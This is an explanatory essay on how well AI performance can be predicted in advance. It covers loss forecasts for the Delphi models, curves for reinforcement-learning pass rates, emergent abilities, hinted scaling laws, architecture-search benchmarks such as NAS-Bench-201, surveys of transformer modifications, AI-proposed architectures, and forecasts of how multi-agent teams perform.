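In 2026 several teams published forecasts before training the models. The most thorough test so far is Delphi, a family of 88 language models from an open project called Marin. According to *Meta Models* (2026), all 88 share one recipe, and 81 are small, with budgets of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The other seven are much larger. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the team's recorded forecast for the largest model was within 0.2% of its final loss. That model has 25 billion parameters and took about 300 times as much computation as the forecast.

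*Meta Models* compares several ways of forecasting the seven large models from the 81 small ones:

| Method | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, fitted to the small models | 0.149 |
| The Delphi team's own forecast | 0.018 |
| A machine-learning predictor that corrects the Chinchilla formula | 0.009 |

The Chinchilla formula's error is about three times the difference it predicts between Chinchilla and Gopher (though the two were measured on different text), so a developer who relied on it could easily have made the wrong choice. Marin's own forecast was about eight times more accurate. The predictor did better still, but only after the results were known. Its error was about 0.005 for models with a budget of 10²¹ operations and 0.032 for the one with 10²³. This is consistent with forecasts getting worse the further they extrapolate, though one model isn't much evidence.

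Marin then tried a mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team had forecast a loss of 2.252 and that the finished model's loss was lower. A loss below the forecast is still a forecasting error, and a team can beat its forecasts by making them cautious.

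The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones using up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. All five had losses within 1% of the predicted values.

Forecasters now have a good record of predicting the loss of models at a hundred to ten thousand times the scale of their small ones, as long as they build the large model the same way. Each of these teams had already trained small versions of the architecture, so none of them forecast the loss of an architecture that nobody had trained.

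### Forecasting reinforcement learning

After the main training run, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage produces much of the step-by-step reasoning in current models, and developers now spend heavily on it.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for a predictable way to do it. They didn't measure loss. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at mathematics problems that succeed, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

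R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, M is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C is the computation used so far, H is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness. They measured s at about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, a run has made 50% of its possible gain when C equals H, 80% at twice H and 94% at four times H.

They tested the curve on two models:

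| Model | Fitted up to | Extrapolated to | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 times |

In both cases, the rest of the run closely followed the curve. Three repeats of the best recipe gave an error margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling, or two percentage points of pass rate.

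These distances are tiny compared with the factor of ten thousand that OpenAI claimed for its forecast of GPT-4's loss. The forecast also covered the remainder of the same run, after a third to a half of it was complete. Such a forecast helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it is of little use before the run begins.

The formula itself explains part of the difficulty. While C is much smaller than H, the gain is approximately

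(M − R₀) × (C/H)^s

If s is 2, doubling the possible gain and making H about 1.4 times larger leaves this expression unchanged. Two runs can therefore look identical early on even though one will eventually gain twice as much as the other. A forecaster can tell them apart only once their curves begin to bend.

Details of the recipe can change the ceiling a lot. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 only by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. Training became unstable with some other settings after about 4,000 hours, and nobody could have forecast this by fitting a curve to the stable part.

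*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most teams can't afford to train for long enough to see the plateau. Many instead fit a simpler law, in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, reports a long run of such improvement. This law must eventually fail, because pass rates can't exceed 100%, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that both laws fitted early training almost perfectly. Forecasts for mathematics held up well to twice the computation, while those for coding and planning were less dependable because training was noisier.

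Khatri's team measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training data, so their forecasts apply to problems similar to those used in training. They warn that they didn't fully study how the gains carry over to other tests. In their small-batch runs, the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising after performance on outside tests stopped improving.

### Does the test create the jump?

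Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to emergent abilities, where small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰:

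| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy on single tokens could rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.99 across a series of models. If the same models were scored on whole answers, the first would score near zero and the last would seem to have suddenly learned the task.

I think this reply is right about many of the jumps, but they still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the jump is real for someone who needs the number. The reply also leads to a better way to forecast. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate it and then calculate the chance of a fully correct answer.

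The calculation magnifies forecasting errors, however. If a forecaster expects per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the truth is 0.94, the score on ten-token answers will be 54% rather than 60%. On 100-token answers, a drop in per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the score from 37% to 13%. A model's mistakes also aren't independent, since a model that goes wrong early in a calculation will usually get the rest wrong.

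Lourie and colleagues accept that changing how a task is scored sometimes removes a jump in performance, but they cite a later study in which other jumps remained "stubbornly emergent".

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast too, even though each answer is a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that whether a model picks the right answer also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most probable wrong answer 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.40. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every wrong answer changes with scale.

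### Abilities that small models don't have

OpenAI did forecast one ability of GPT-4, writing short computer programs. It used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered its forecasts before training had finished, using only information from before the run. The smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing budget. OpenAI fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate has the same effect as looking at single tokens. If a program is correct only when every token is, its pass rate is the product of each token's probability of being correct, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Such sums tend to change smoothly, as loss does.

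OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, whose results it published as a chart, and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method needs every small model to solve every problem at least once, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Measuring a very low pass rate takes many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries still has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. So OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's improvement only on problems that smaller models sometimes solved.

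For some tasks, extending the trend from smaller models predicts a change in the wrong direction. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth making, regardless of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at this, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho's result, that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly as loss fell, suggests that such trouble is common. For a task to count as predictable, its score had to lie close to a simple curve,

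y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a chosen text, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Some of the failures had ordinary causes. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one laboratory's results showed no trend because its models' losses were all too similar, and a trend appeared in another laboratory's wider range of models. On CommonsenseQA, one laboratory found a clean curve and another found scores that rose and fell, and the two had used different numbers of answer choices.

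Lourie and colleagues therefore describe downstream scaling laws, which predict scores on particular tasks, as unreliable under current practice, though they allow that better methods may fix this. They advise checking that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast. However, a check on small models can miss a jump that happens only in larger ones.

The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* made better forecasts than standard curves without assuming any particular shape. But it also uses the changes in a model's scores so far, so it mostly helps people whose training run is already under way.

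### Giving small models a hint

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful information from models that score zero. They make the test easier by giving the model part of the solution, then vary how much they give. They used three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation.** The model sees the first part of a worked solution.
- **Masking.** The model sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
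- **Mixing.** A stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

Delphi models trained with fewer than about 10²² operations scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with more than 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly as the hints got longer, and a longer hint had much the same effect as a larger model.

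Revealing part of the solution can therefore substitute for computation. As a made-up example, suppose that revealing another 20% of the solution helps as much as a tenfold increase in computation. A small model that sees 60% of the solution should score about the same as a model with 1,000 times the computing budget and no hint. The actual method fits one S-shaped curve to the results of all the small models at all levels of help, then uses the curve to forecast how a large model will score with no help.

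The largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within 3 percentage points by using the mixing method on models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's budget. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Adding models with a tenth of the budget reduced its error only to 12 points. Across several families of models, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3 on three tests: GSM8K, AIME (a school mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions from experts).

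This is the best answer so far to the problem of forecasting from zero, but all the models already existed, so nobody had to commit to a forecast in advance. The most accurate version also needed a second model to give the hints, while truncation and masking need only worked solutions. The second model only has to do better on the test than the small models it helps, so the team could use one with 8 billion parameters and show it the solutions.

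The hinted curve, like the others, describes one family of models. A developer can't use the Delphi fit to predict how a different architecture would do on GSM8K, or how Delphi models would do after a change in their training data.

van Adrichem and colleagues hope that safety teams will use such forecasts to anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities. To do so, a team would have to think of the capability beforehand, write a test for it and supply the solutions. For an attack on a known type of computer system, experts could probably do this. They can't write worked solutions for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

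## Comparing thousands of possible architectures

A scaling law describes models that share one architecture, so a developer can't use it to choose an architecture. Researchers usually choose one by building many candidates and comparing them. When a program picks the candidates, they call this neural architecture search.

Every such comparison starts from a design space, the set of all systems that a stated set of design choices allows. The search can't find a design outside this space.

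### A complete table of 15,625 networks

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, defined a design space small enough to test completely. Its networks sort small photographs into classes. Each network contains 15 copies of a unit called a cell, and only the inside of the cell varies. A cell has four points, and every point has a connection to each later one, which makes six connections. Each connection has one of five operations:

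- drop the connection
- pass the data on unchanged
- recombine the values at each position in the image, using learned weights
- combine each position with its neighbours, using learned weights
- average each position with its neighbours

Six choices with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. Some are useless. For example, 125 lack all three connections to the last point, so the cell passes nothing on. A fifth point would raise the number of connections to ten and the number of architectures to nearly ten million, so only very small spaces can have a complete table.

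Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 networks with the same procedure on three sets of photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, the best network classified 94.37% of test photographs correctly. ResNet, a well-known design by human experts, got 93.97%. Someone who had trained only ResNet would not have known that the best network was just 0.4 percentage points better.

Researchers can also use the table to test search methods. A search program can look up each result instead of training the network, so a search that would normally take hours takes seconds. Researchers can then repeat the search 500 times and see how much of its success is luck.

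They can also check whether a design that works well on one set of photographs works well on another. Across the whole table, the rankings on the three sets broadly agreed. They agreed much less among the best designs, probably because those designs perform so similarly that chance and the peculiarities of each set determine their order.

### Random sampling, evolution and gradients

Random sampling needs only a design space and a budget. The program picks n designs at random, trains them and returns the best. The chance that at least one of them is in the best fraction q of the space is

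1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 60 random samples, the chance of getting at least one design from the top 5% is about 95%, whether the space contains thousands of designs or trillions. The method fails when good designs are very rare. If only one combination in 10³⁰ works, as in the worst case for Loosemore's builders, no sample of practical size will include it.

Evolutionary search also starts with random designs. The program then repeatedly picks one of the better designs, changes one of its choices, trains the result, adds it to the pool and removes an older design. This needs fewer training runs than random sampling to find a good design if designs similar to a good one tend to be good. But if an improvement takes several changes, and each change alone makes the network worse, the search may never find it.

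Gradient-based search avoids training each candidate architecture separately. DARTS, one such method, puts all the possible operations on every connection and gives each an adjustable strength. Training sets these strengths along with the network's weights, and the program then keeps the strongest operation on each connection. One training run replaces thousands, but the program returns only part of the network it trained, and an operation that helped alongside four others may be useless alone.

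Dong and Yang ran ten search methods on CIFAR-10 and tested the designs they returned on all three sets. These are the average test accuracies for some of them:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| Random sampling with shared weights | 84.07% | 52.31% | 26.28% |
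| Best design in the table | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

DARTS chose "pass the data on unchanged" for every connection, so the resulting cell only multiplies its input by four. Dong and Yang suggest that the method's settings, which its inventors had chosen for a different design space, may have caused this.

Evolutionary search beat random sampling on all three datasets. But on CIFAR-10 its advantage was only 0.22 points, and each method's results typically varied by 0.3 points or more from run to run, so a single random search would beat a single evolutionary search about a third of the time.

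In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) had already found that a random search that stopped unpromising networks early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on two standard benchmarks. When random designs do nearly as well as carefully selected ones, most of the credit belongs to the people who chose which designs the search could consider.

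### Cheap measurements and lucky winners

Searches have to measure many designs, so researchers use proxies, which are quick measurements that predict the results of slower ones. A common proxy is a short training run. In NAS-Bench-201, full training takes 200 passes through the photographs, but the table also includes results from a 12-pass schedule. Dong and Yang think these short runs ranked the designs well, and that this may be why random sampling and evolution did so much better than most methods that used shared weights.

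With shared weights, the program trains one large network that contains every design in the space, then scores each design using its part of that network. This saves even more computation, but the weights are a compromise between thousands of designs and may suit none of them. In the table above, random sampling scored almost 10 points lower on CIFAR-10 with shared weights than without them. Yet Li and Talwalkar got their best results with shared weights, including a record score on PTB, a language benchmark. A proxy that works in one space can fail in another, so researchers have to fully train some of the candidates to find out whether it works in theirs.

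Picking the best of many measurements also exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest score will typically be about one point above the average, and this advantage will disappear when somebody retrains the winner.

### Comparing populations of networks

*Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by comparing populations of networks instead of individual winners. A researcher samples many networks from a design space, trains them and calculates what share have an error below each level. The researcher then restricts one design choice and repeats the process. For example, suppose that 20% of the networks have an error below some level, and that this rises to 35% if layers may never get narrower towards the output. One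 lucky network couldn't cause such a shift, so the restriction is probably a good rule.

Radosavovic and colleagues refined the space in this way until they arrived at RegNet, a small space of simple, regular networks for classifying images. Its main rule is that the widths in a good network follow a straight line, and the designer then rounds them to a few fixed values. In a made-up example, widths of 24, 44, 64, 84, 104 and 124 might become 24, 48, 48, 96, 96 and 96. With comparable training and computation, RegNet models were more accurate than EfficientNet, a popular family of image networks, and up to five times faster on graphics processors.

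Designers can apply this rule to a network that nobody has trained. But the rule is an observed pattern, and designers can't tell from it where it stops working. Networks for a different kind of data would need a new survey.

### Which published improvements still help?

Researchers have published many changes to the transformer, usually with experiments in which the change helped. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented many of them in a single codebase. They compared 51 variants with an ordinary transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings the same and usually matching either the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

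Only 15 of the 51 finished with a lower loss than the ordinary transformer, and for a couple of those the improvement was about what chance could produce. Most of the useful changes were small, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search, ended with a loss of 1.863, compared with 1.838 for the ordinary transformer.

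The shared settings may have suited the ordinary transformer better than its rivals, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 more configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. This improved its loss after a short training run from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also argued that a really useful change shouldn't need special settings. That standard is sensible for a developer who wants a safe improvement, but it will reject some designs that would work well with different settings. Mistakes in the code are a less likely explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said they were correct.

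The survey did identify changes that lasted. SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer, lowered the loss to 1.789 with almost no slowdown. Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 mostly newer changes against an ordinary transformer that already included SwiGLU.

Zhao and colleagues first measured chance variation by training their 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times. The average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six of the changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six did worse by more than two, and seven made no clear difference.

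With 19 comparisons, about one change will pass a one-in-twenty threshold by luck, so Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, which only two improvements passed. HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep a network's values in a stable range, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Softpick, which lets attention ignore some words completely, gained 0.9 points and also trained properly at that size.

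Loss would have been a poor proxy for the effect of some of these changes on test scores. Replacing the usual attention formula with sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 points.

### Rankings that change with size

Several promising changes still helped at 3 billion parameters, but they ranked quite differently than at 1.2 billion. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, had trained over 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and also found that the best architecture changed with size.

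The Evolved Transformer is a good example. These are its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Approximate size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 million parameters | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| 60–79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| 220 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| 0.7–1 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| 2–3 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The two small leads might be luck, but a researcher who tested only those sizes would have no reason to expect a 3-point deficit at a larger size. The problem was more serious for Performer, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. Roughly tripling its size improved its pre-training score by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer.

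A developer can guard against this by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing the trends. The survey then takes several times more compute, and it still relies on the trends continuing.

### Testing one skill at a time

Small models may also be hard to compare because ordinary tests can't detect the differences between them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) studied models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research. At that scale, changing the random starting point or the order of the training text can shift test accuracy by 2% to 4%. None of the models could answer even a simple question that required linking two facts.

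Allen-Zhu instead trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial data, with a separate task for each skill:

- **Depo** gives the model a shuffled list of links between items and asks which item comes a certain number of links after another.
- **Brevo** asks for everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly.
- **Capo** measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.
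- **Mano** requires arithmetic with several steps, without writing down any of them.
- **Lano** tests whether a model can learn nested structure like that of grammar.

Artificial data can include as many examples of a skill as a small model needs, so researchers can see differences in how well architectures learn the skill.

These experiments led Allen-Zhu to propose Canon layers, which update the model's representation of each token by adding a weighted mix of that token and the three before it. They increase a transformer's parameters by less than 0.2%, but they roughly doubled the number of links that small models could follow.

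He also added Canon layers to linear models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. With these layers, a simple linear model called GLA did about as well as the more complex Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, checked these findings in 64 training runs. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

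| Finding from small artificial tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet | Differences within chance variation | Confirmed |
| Among linear models, Canon layers help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Confirmed |
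| Linear models are worse at finding facts in a text | Visible but less convincing | Confirmed |
| Linear models are slower to learn questions with several links | Untestable | Still untestable |

Transformers with Canon layers had a higher average score than ordinary transformers in all eight matched pairs of runs. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score with about 30% less training text. To test how well models find facts, Allen-Zhu gave them five people's birth years mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, then asked for one of the years. Transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, while linear models were right 72% to 98% of the time.

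The last row remains open because almost every model scored close to chance on questions with two links, which left no useful differences to compare. Today's commercial models answer such questions easily, but they get far more training than is feasible in an architecture survey.

This is the best evidence so far that small experiments can predict which of two architectures will do better at a much larger size. The artificial runs used 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the large ones, and their networks were about 80 times smaller. They predicted which design would do better, but not by how much, and the 30% saving appeared only in the large runs.

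Allen-Zhu designed the tasks, proposed the layers and ran the large tests himself, so an independent repeat would be valuable. His transformers with Canon layers also used a different way of encoding word positions, so the gain is the combined effect of both changes.

### Letting AI systems propose the designs

A conventional search can only combine options that people have listed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, removed that limit by having language models propose new architectures and write the code. They first called the paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, tries to improve DeltaNet, a linear model, in three stages:

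1. It trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters, of which 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks.
2. The team chose about 150 of these for training at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art.
3. They trained five at 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on 14 measures of accuracy.

The best of the five scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average. The human-designed Mamba2 scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet, so Xu and colleagues describe their gain as nearly three times as large.

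The gains are so small that chance matters. If these scores vary as much as those of Zhao and colleagues, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The 0.97-point gain would then probably be real, but the 0.34-point gain could easily be luck, so the ratio between them is almost meaningless. The 0.97 also belongs to the best of five finalists, whose average gain was 0.56. Their average gain was 0.77 on the tests that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six new tests, so some of the apparent progress probably came from fitting the designs to the tests.

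The first stage gave the system little to learn from. DeltaNet with 20 million parameters averages 32.05% on eight of the tests, about what random guessing would score. The search also used only 500 questions from each test, so a score near 50% would vary by about 2 points by chance. Training loss gave a steadier signal, but it counted for only a third of the overall score. Another third was a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty.

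The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, which might have closed the gap.

Xu and colleagues stress that the number of successful designs rose almost in a straight line as the system ran more experiments. This shows that the system hadn't run out of ideas, but a system that learned nothing and succeeded 6% of the time would produce the same line. Most of the components in the 105 successful designs weren't new. A language model attributed 48.6% of them to published research, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% to original ideas.

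Newer systems use similar methods. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), for example, describes a system that repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps track of what worked. The paper reports that the system beat human experts on a benchmark that runs on one graphics processor. It also claims to prove that the system converges to the best result among the configurations it can reach. Trying every configuration would provide the same guarantee, which doesn't indicate how good that best result is.

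*AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system that designs and runs its own experiments. The system was tested with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three problems, including how to train a language model. The two models found qualitatively different solutions to every problem, and neither model was consistently better. A design found by one such search is therefore unlikely to be the only good one.

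Language models may be better at starting an architecture search than at finishing it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) found that their proposals improved a design quickly and then stopped helping, while a conventional search starting from the resulting design improved it further. The paper attributes the stall to each proposal being nearly an independent guess, so the language model doesn't systematically test how several choices work together.

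### Choosing a design or predicting one

A search usually ends by selecting a network that somebody has already trained, so the network's accuracy is measured rather than predicted. Designers can make predictions when results from some designs carry over to untested designs or to larger versions. RegNet's rule about widths and Allen-Zhu's comparisons both carry over in this way. The early success of the Evolved Transformer, by contrast, was a poor guide to its performance at larger sizes.

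A complete table allows a fair test of this kind of prediction. For example, a researcher could fit a formula to 500 of the designs in NAS-Bench-201 and check it against the other 15,125. If it worked, it would predict a network's accuracy from its design alone, though only for networks built from the same five operations and trained in the same way.

These surveys carry out much of the systematic testing that Loosemore asked for in 2007. Some results count against his fears. In NAS-Bench-201, random sampling came within 0.7 points of the best possible design on CIFAR-10, so good designs there can't be very rare. But Dong and Yang built that space from parts that already worked in other networks, so the result can't show how common good designs are among all possible mechanisms. A survey also wouldn't reveal that its whole design space was one of the dead ends Loosemore warned about, because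 it could still find plenty of improvements there.

He also wanted to learn which mechanisms produce which kinds of behaviour, and a single accuracy score is little help with that. Allen-Zhu's tasks are more useful because they test skills separately. When Allen-Zhu gave all the architectures Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge than the transformers, but the transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long. A designer who knows this can choose an architecture for the skill that matters most, even if both architectures have the same average score.

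## Predicting systems assembled from several models or agents

Architecture surveys compare single networks, but people mostly use networks as parts of larger systems. People call a language model an agent when it uses its harness to call tools, see the results and decide what to do next. Some developers connect several agents, which divide up a job or check one another's work. A developer who has tested each part would like to use those test results to calculate how well the whole system will perform.

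### Why the scores of the parts aren't enough

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the agent finishes the job with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Real mistakes may follow another pattern. The agent finishes 99% of its jobs if all the mistakes fall on the same 1% of jobs, but only 80% if no job contains more than one mistake.

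The pattern matters even more when agents vote. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the team gives the majority's answer. With independent mistakes, the team is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

Other patterns give quite different results:

| How the mistakes fall | Team's score |
|---|---|
| No question fools more than one agent | 100% |
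| Mistakes are independent | 90% |
| The same questions fool all three agents | 80% |
| Every difficult question fools exactly two agents | 70% |

In the last case, each pair of agents is wrong together on a different tenth of the questions. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time, but their majority vote is wrong 30% of the time. So a developer who knows only that each agent scores 80% can't tell whether voting will help. With proven contracts between components, the developer could answer such questions, but language models have no such contracts.

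*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make systems reliable through redundancy and consensus rather than by improving individual agents. This works only as far as the agents make different mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to share many of theirs. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of r, averaging the estimates of n agents removes as much random error as averaging

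n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents would. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 agents are worth about 9 independent ones and 500 agents are worth about 10. No number of agents is worth more than 10.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar levelling off in a simulation with many agents. Going from 100 agents to 500 raised the realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0%, while a measure of the agents' diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. A second design kept the agents more varied, and its realism score rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. Because both designs used the same language model, testing that model alone couldn't have shown which design would gain more from the extra agents.

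### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made one of the broadest attempts so far to predict how a team of agents will perform. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** An extra agent, the orchestrator, gives work to three others and checks what they produce.
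- **Decentralized.** Three agents debate over several rounds.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send one another some messages.

Kim's team ran all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Anthropic had withdrawn one model before the last two sets, which left 260 combinations. Tools and prompts stayed the same, and the computing budgets were roughly equal. These are the average success rates on five of the sets:

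| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The centralized team raised the score on financial analysis by 81% but halved it on the Minecraft tasks, using the same models. Kim and colleagues found the reason in the records of the runs. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. The first two jobs took almost no work, and the agents used up their budget on messages. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while others looked at regulation and operations.

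Averaged over all the tasks and teams, adding agents lowered the score by 0.3%.

### A formula for teams

Kim and colleagues then fitted a 20-parameter formula to the results. Its inputs include the model's score on general tests, the number of agents and tools, a single agent's success rate, and measures of teamwork such as how many extra turns the team takes and how much work it duplicates.

The formula explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among combinations left out of the fit. A much simpler version, which used only the model's general score, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. That one-point difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation of the 37% figure, which was 17 points between rounds of testing. The measures of teamwork may well matter, but these results give little evidence that they improve the forecast.

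The formula was better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the combinations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. But those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the formula. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble predicting success rates on a new set of tasks.

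They also tried it on three newer models, using the web research tasks. All three models had the same general score, so the formula made the same predictions for each:

| | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
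| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula predicted the centralized team's performance well. But it always predicted that the hybrid team would do best, which it never did. It also ranked a single agent above the centralized and decentralized teams, while both teams outperformed the single agent with all three models. The formula was fitted to models with general scores up to 71, and the newer models scored 75, so this was a far shorter extrapolation than those over which scaling laws for loss have held.

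To use the formula, a developer also has to measure a single agent's success rate on the new task and take the measures of teamwork from records of teams that have already worked together. A developer who has only designed a new kind of team doesn't have these values.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong tasks. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

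### Testing the 45% rule

The formula also led to a simple rule, that adding agents helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts if it succeeds more often. It comes from two terms of the formula. If n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average, those terms add up to

(0.040 − 0.236P) × log(1 + n)

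The logarithm is also standardized. The bracket is positive when P is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of 45%.

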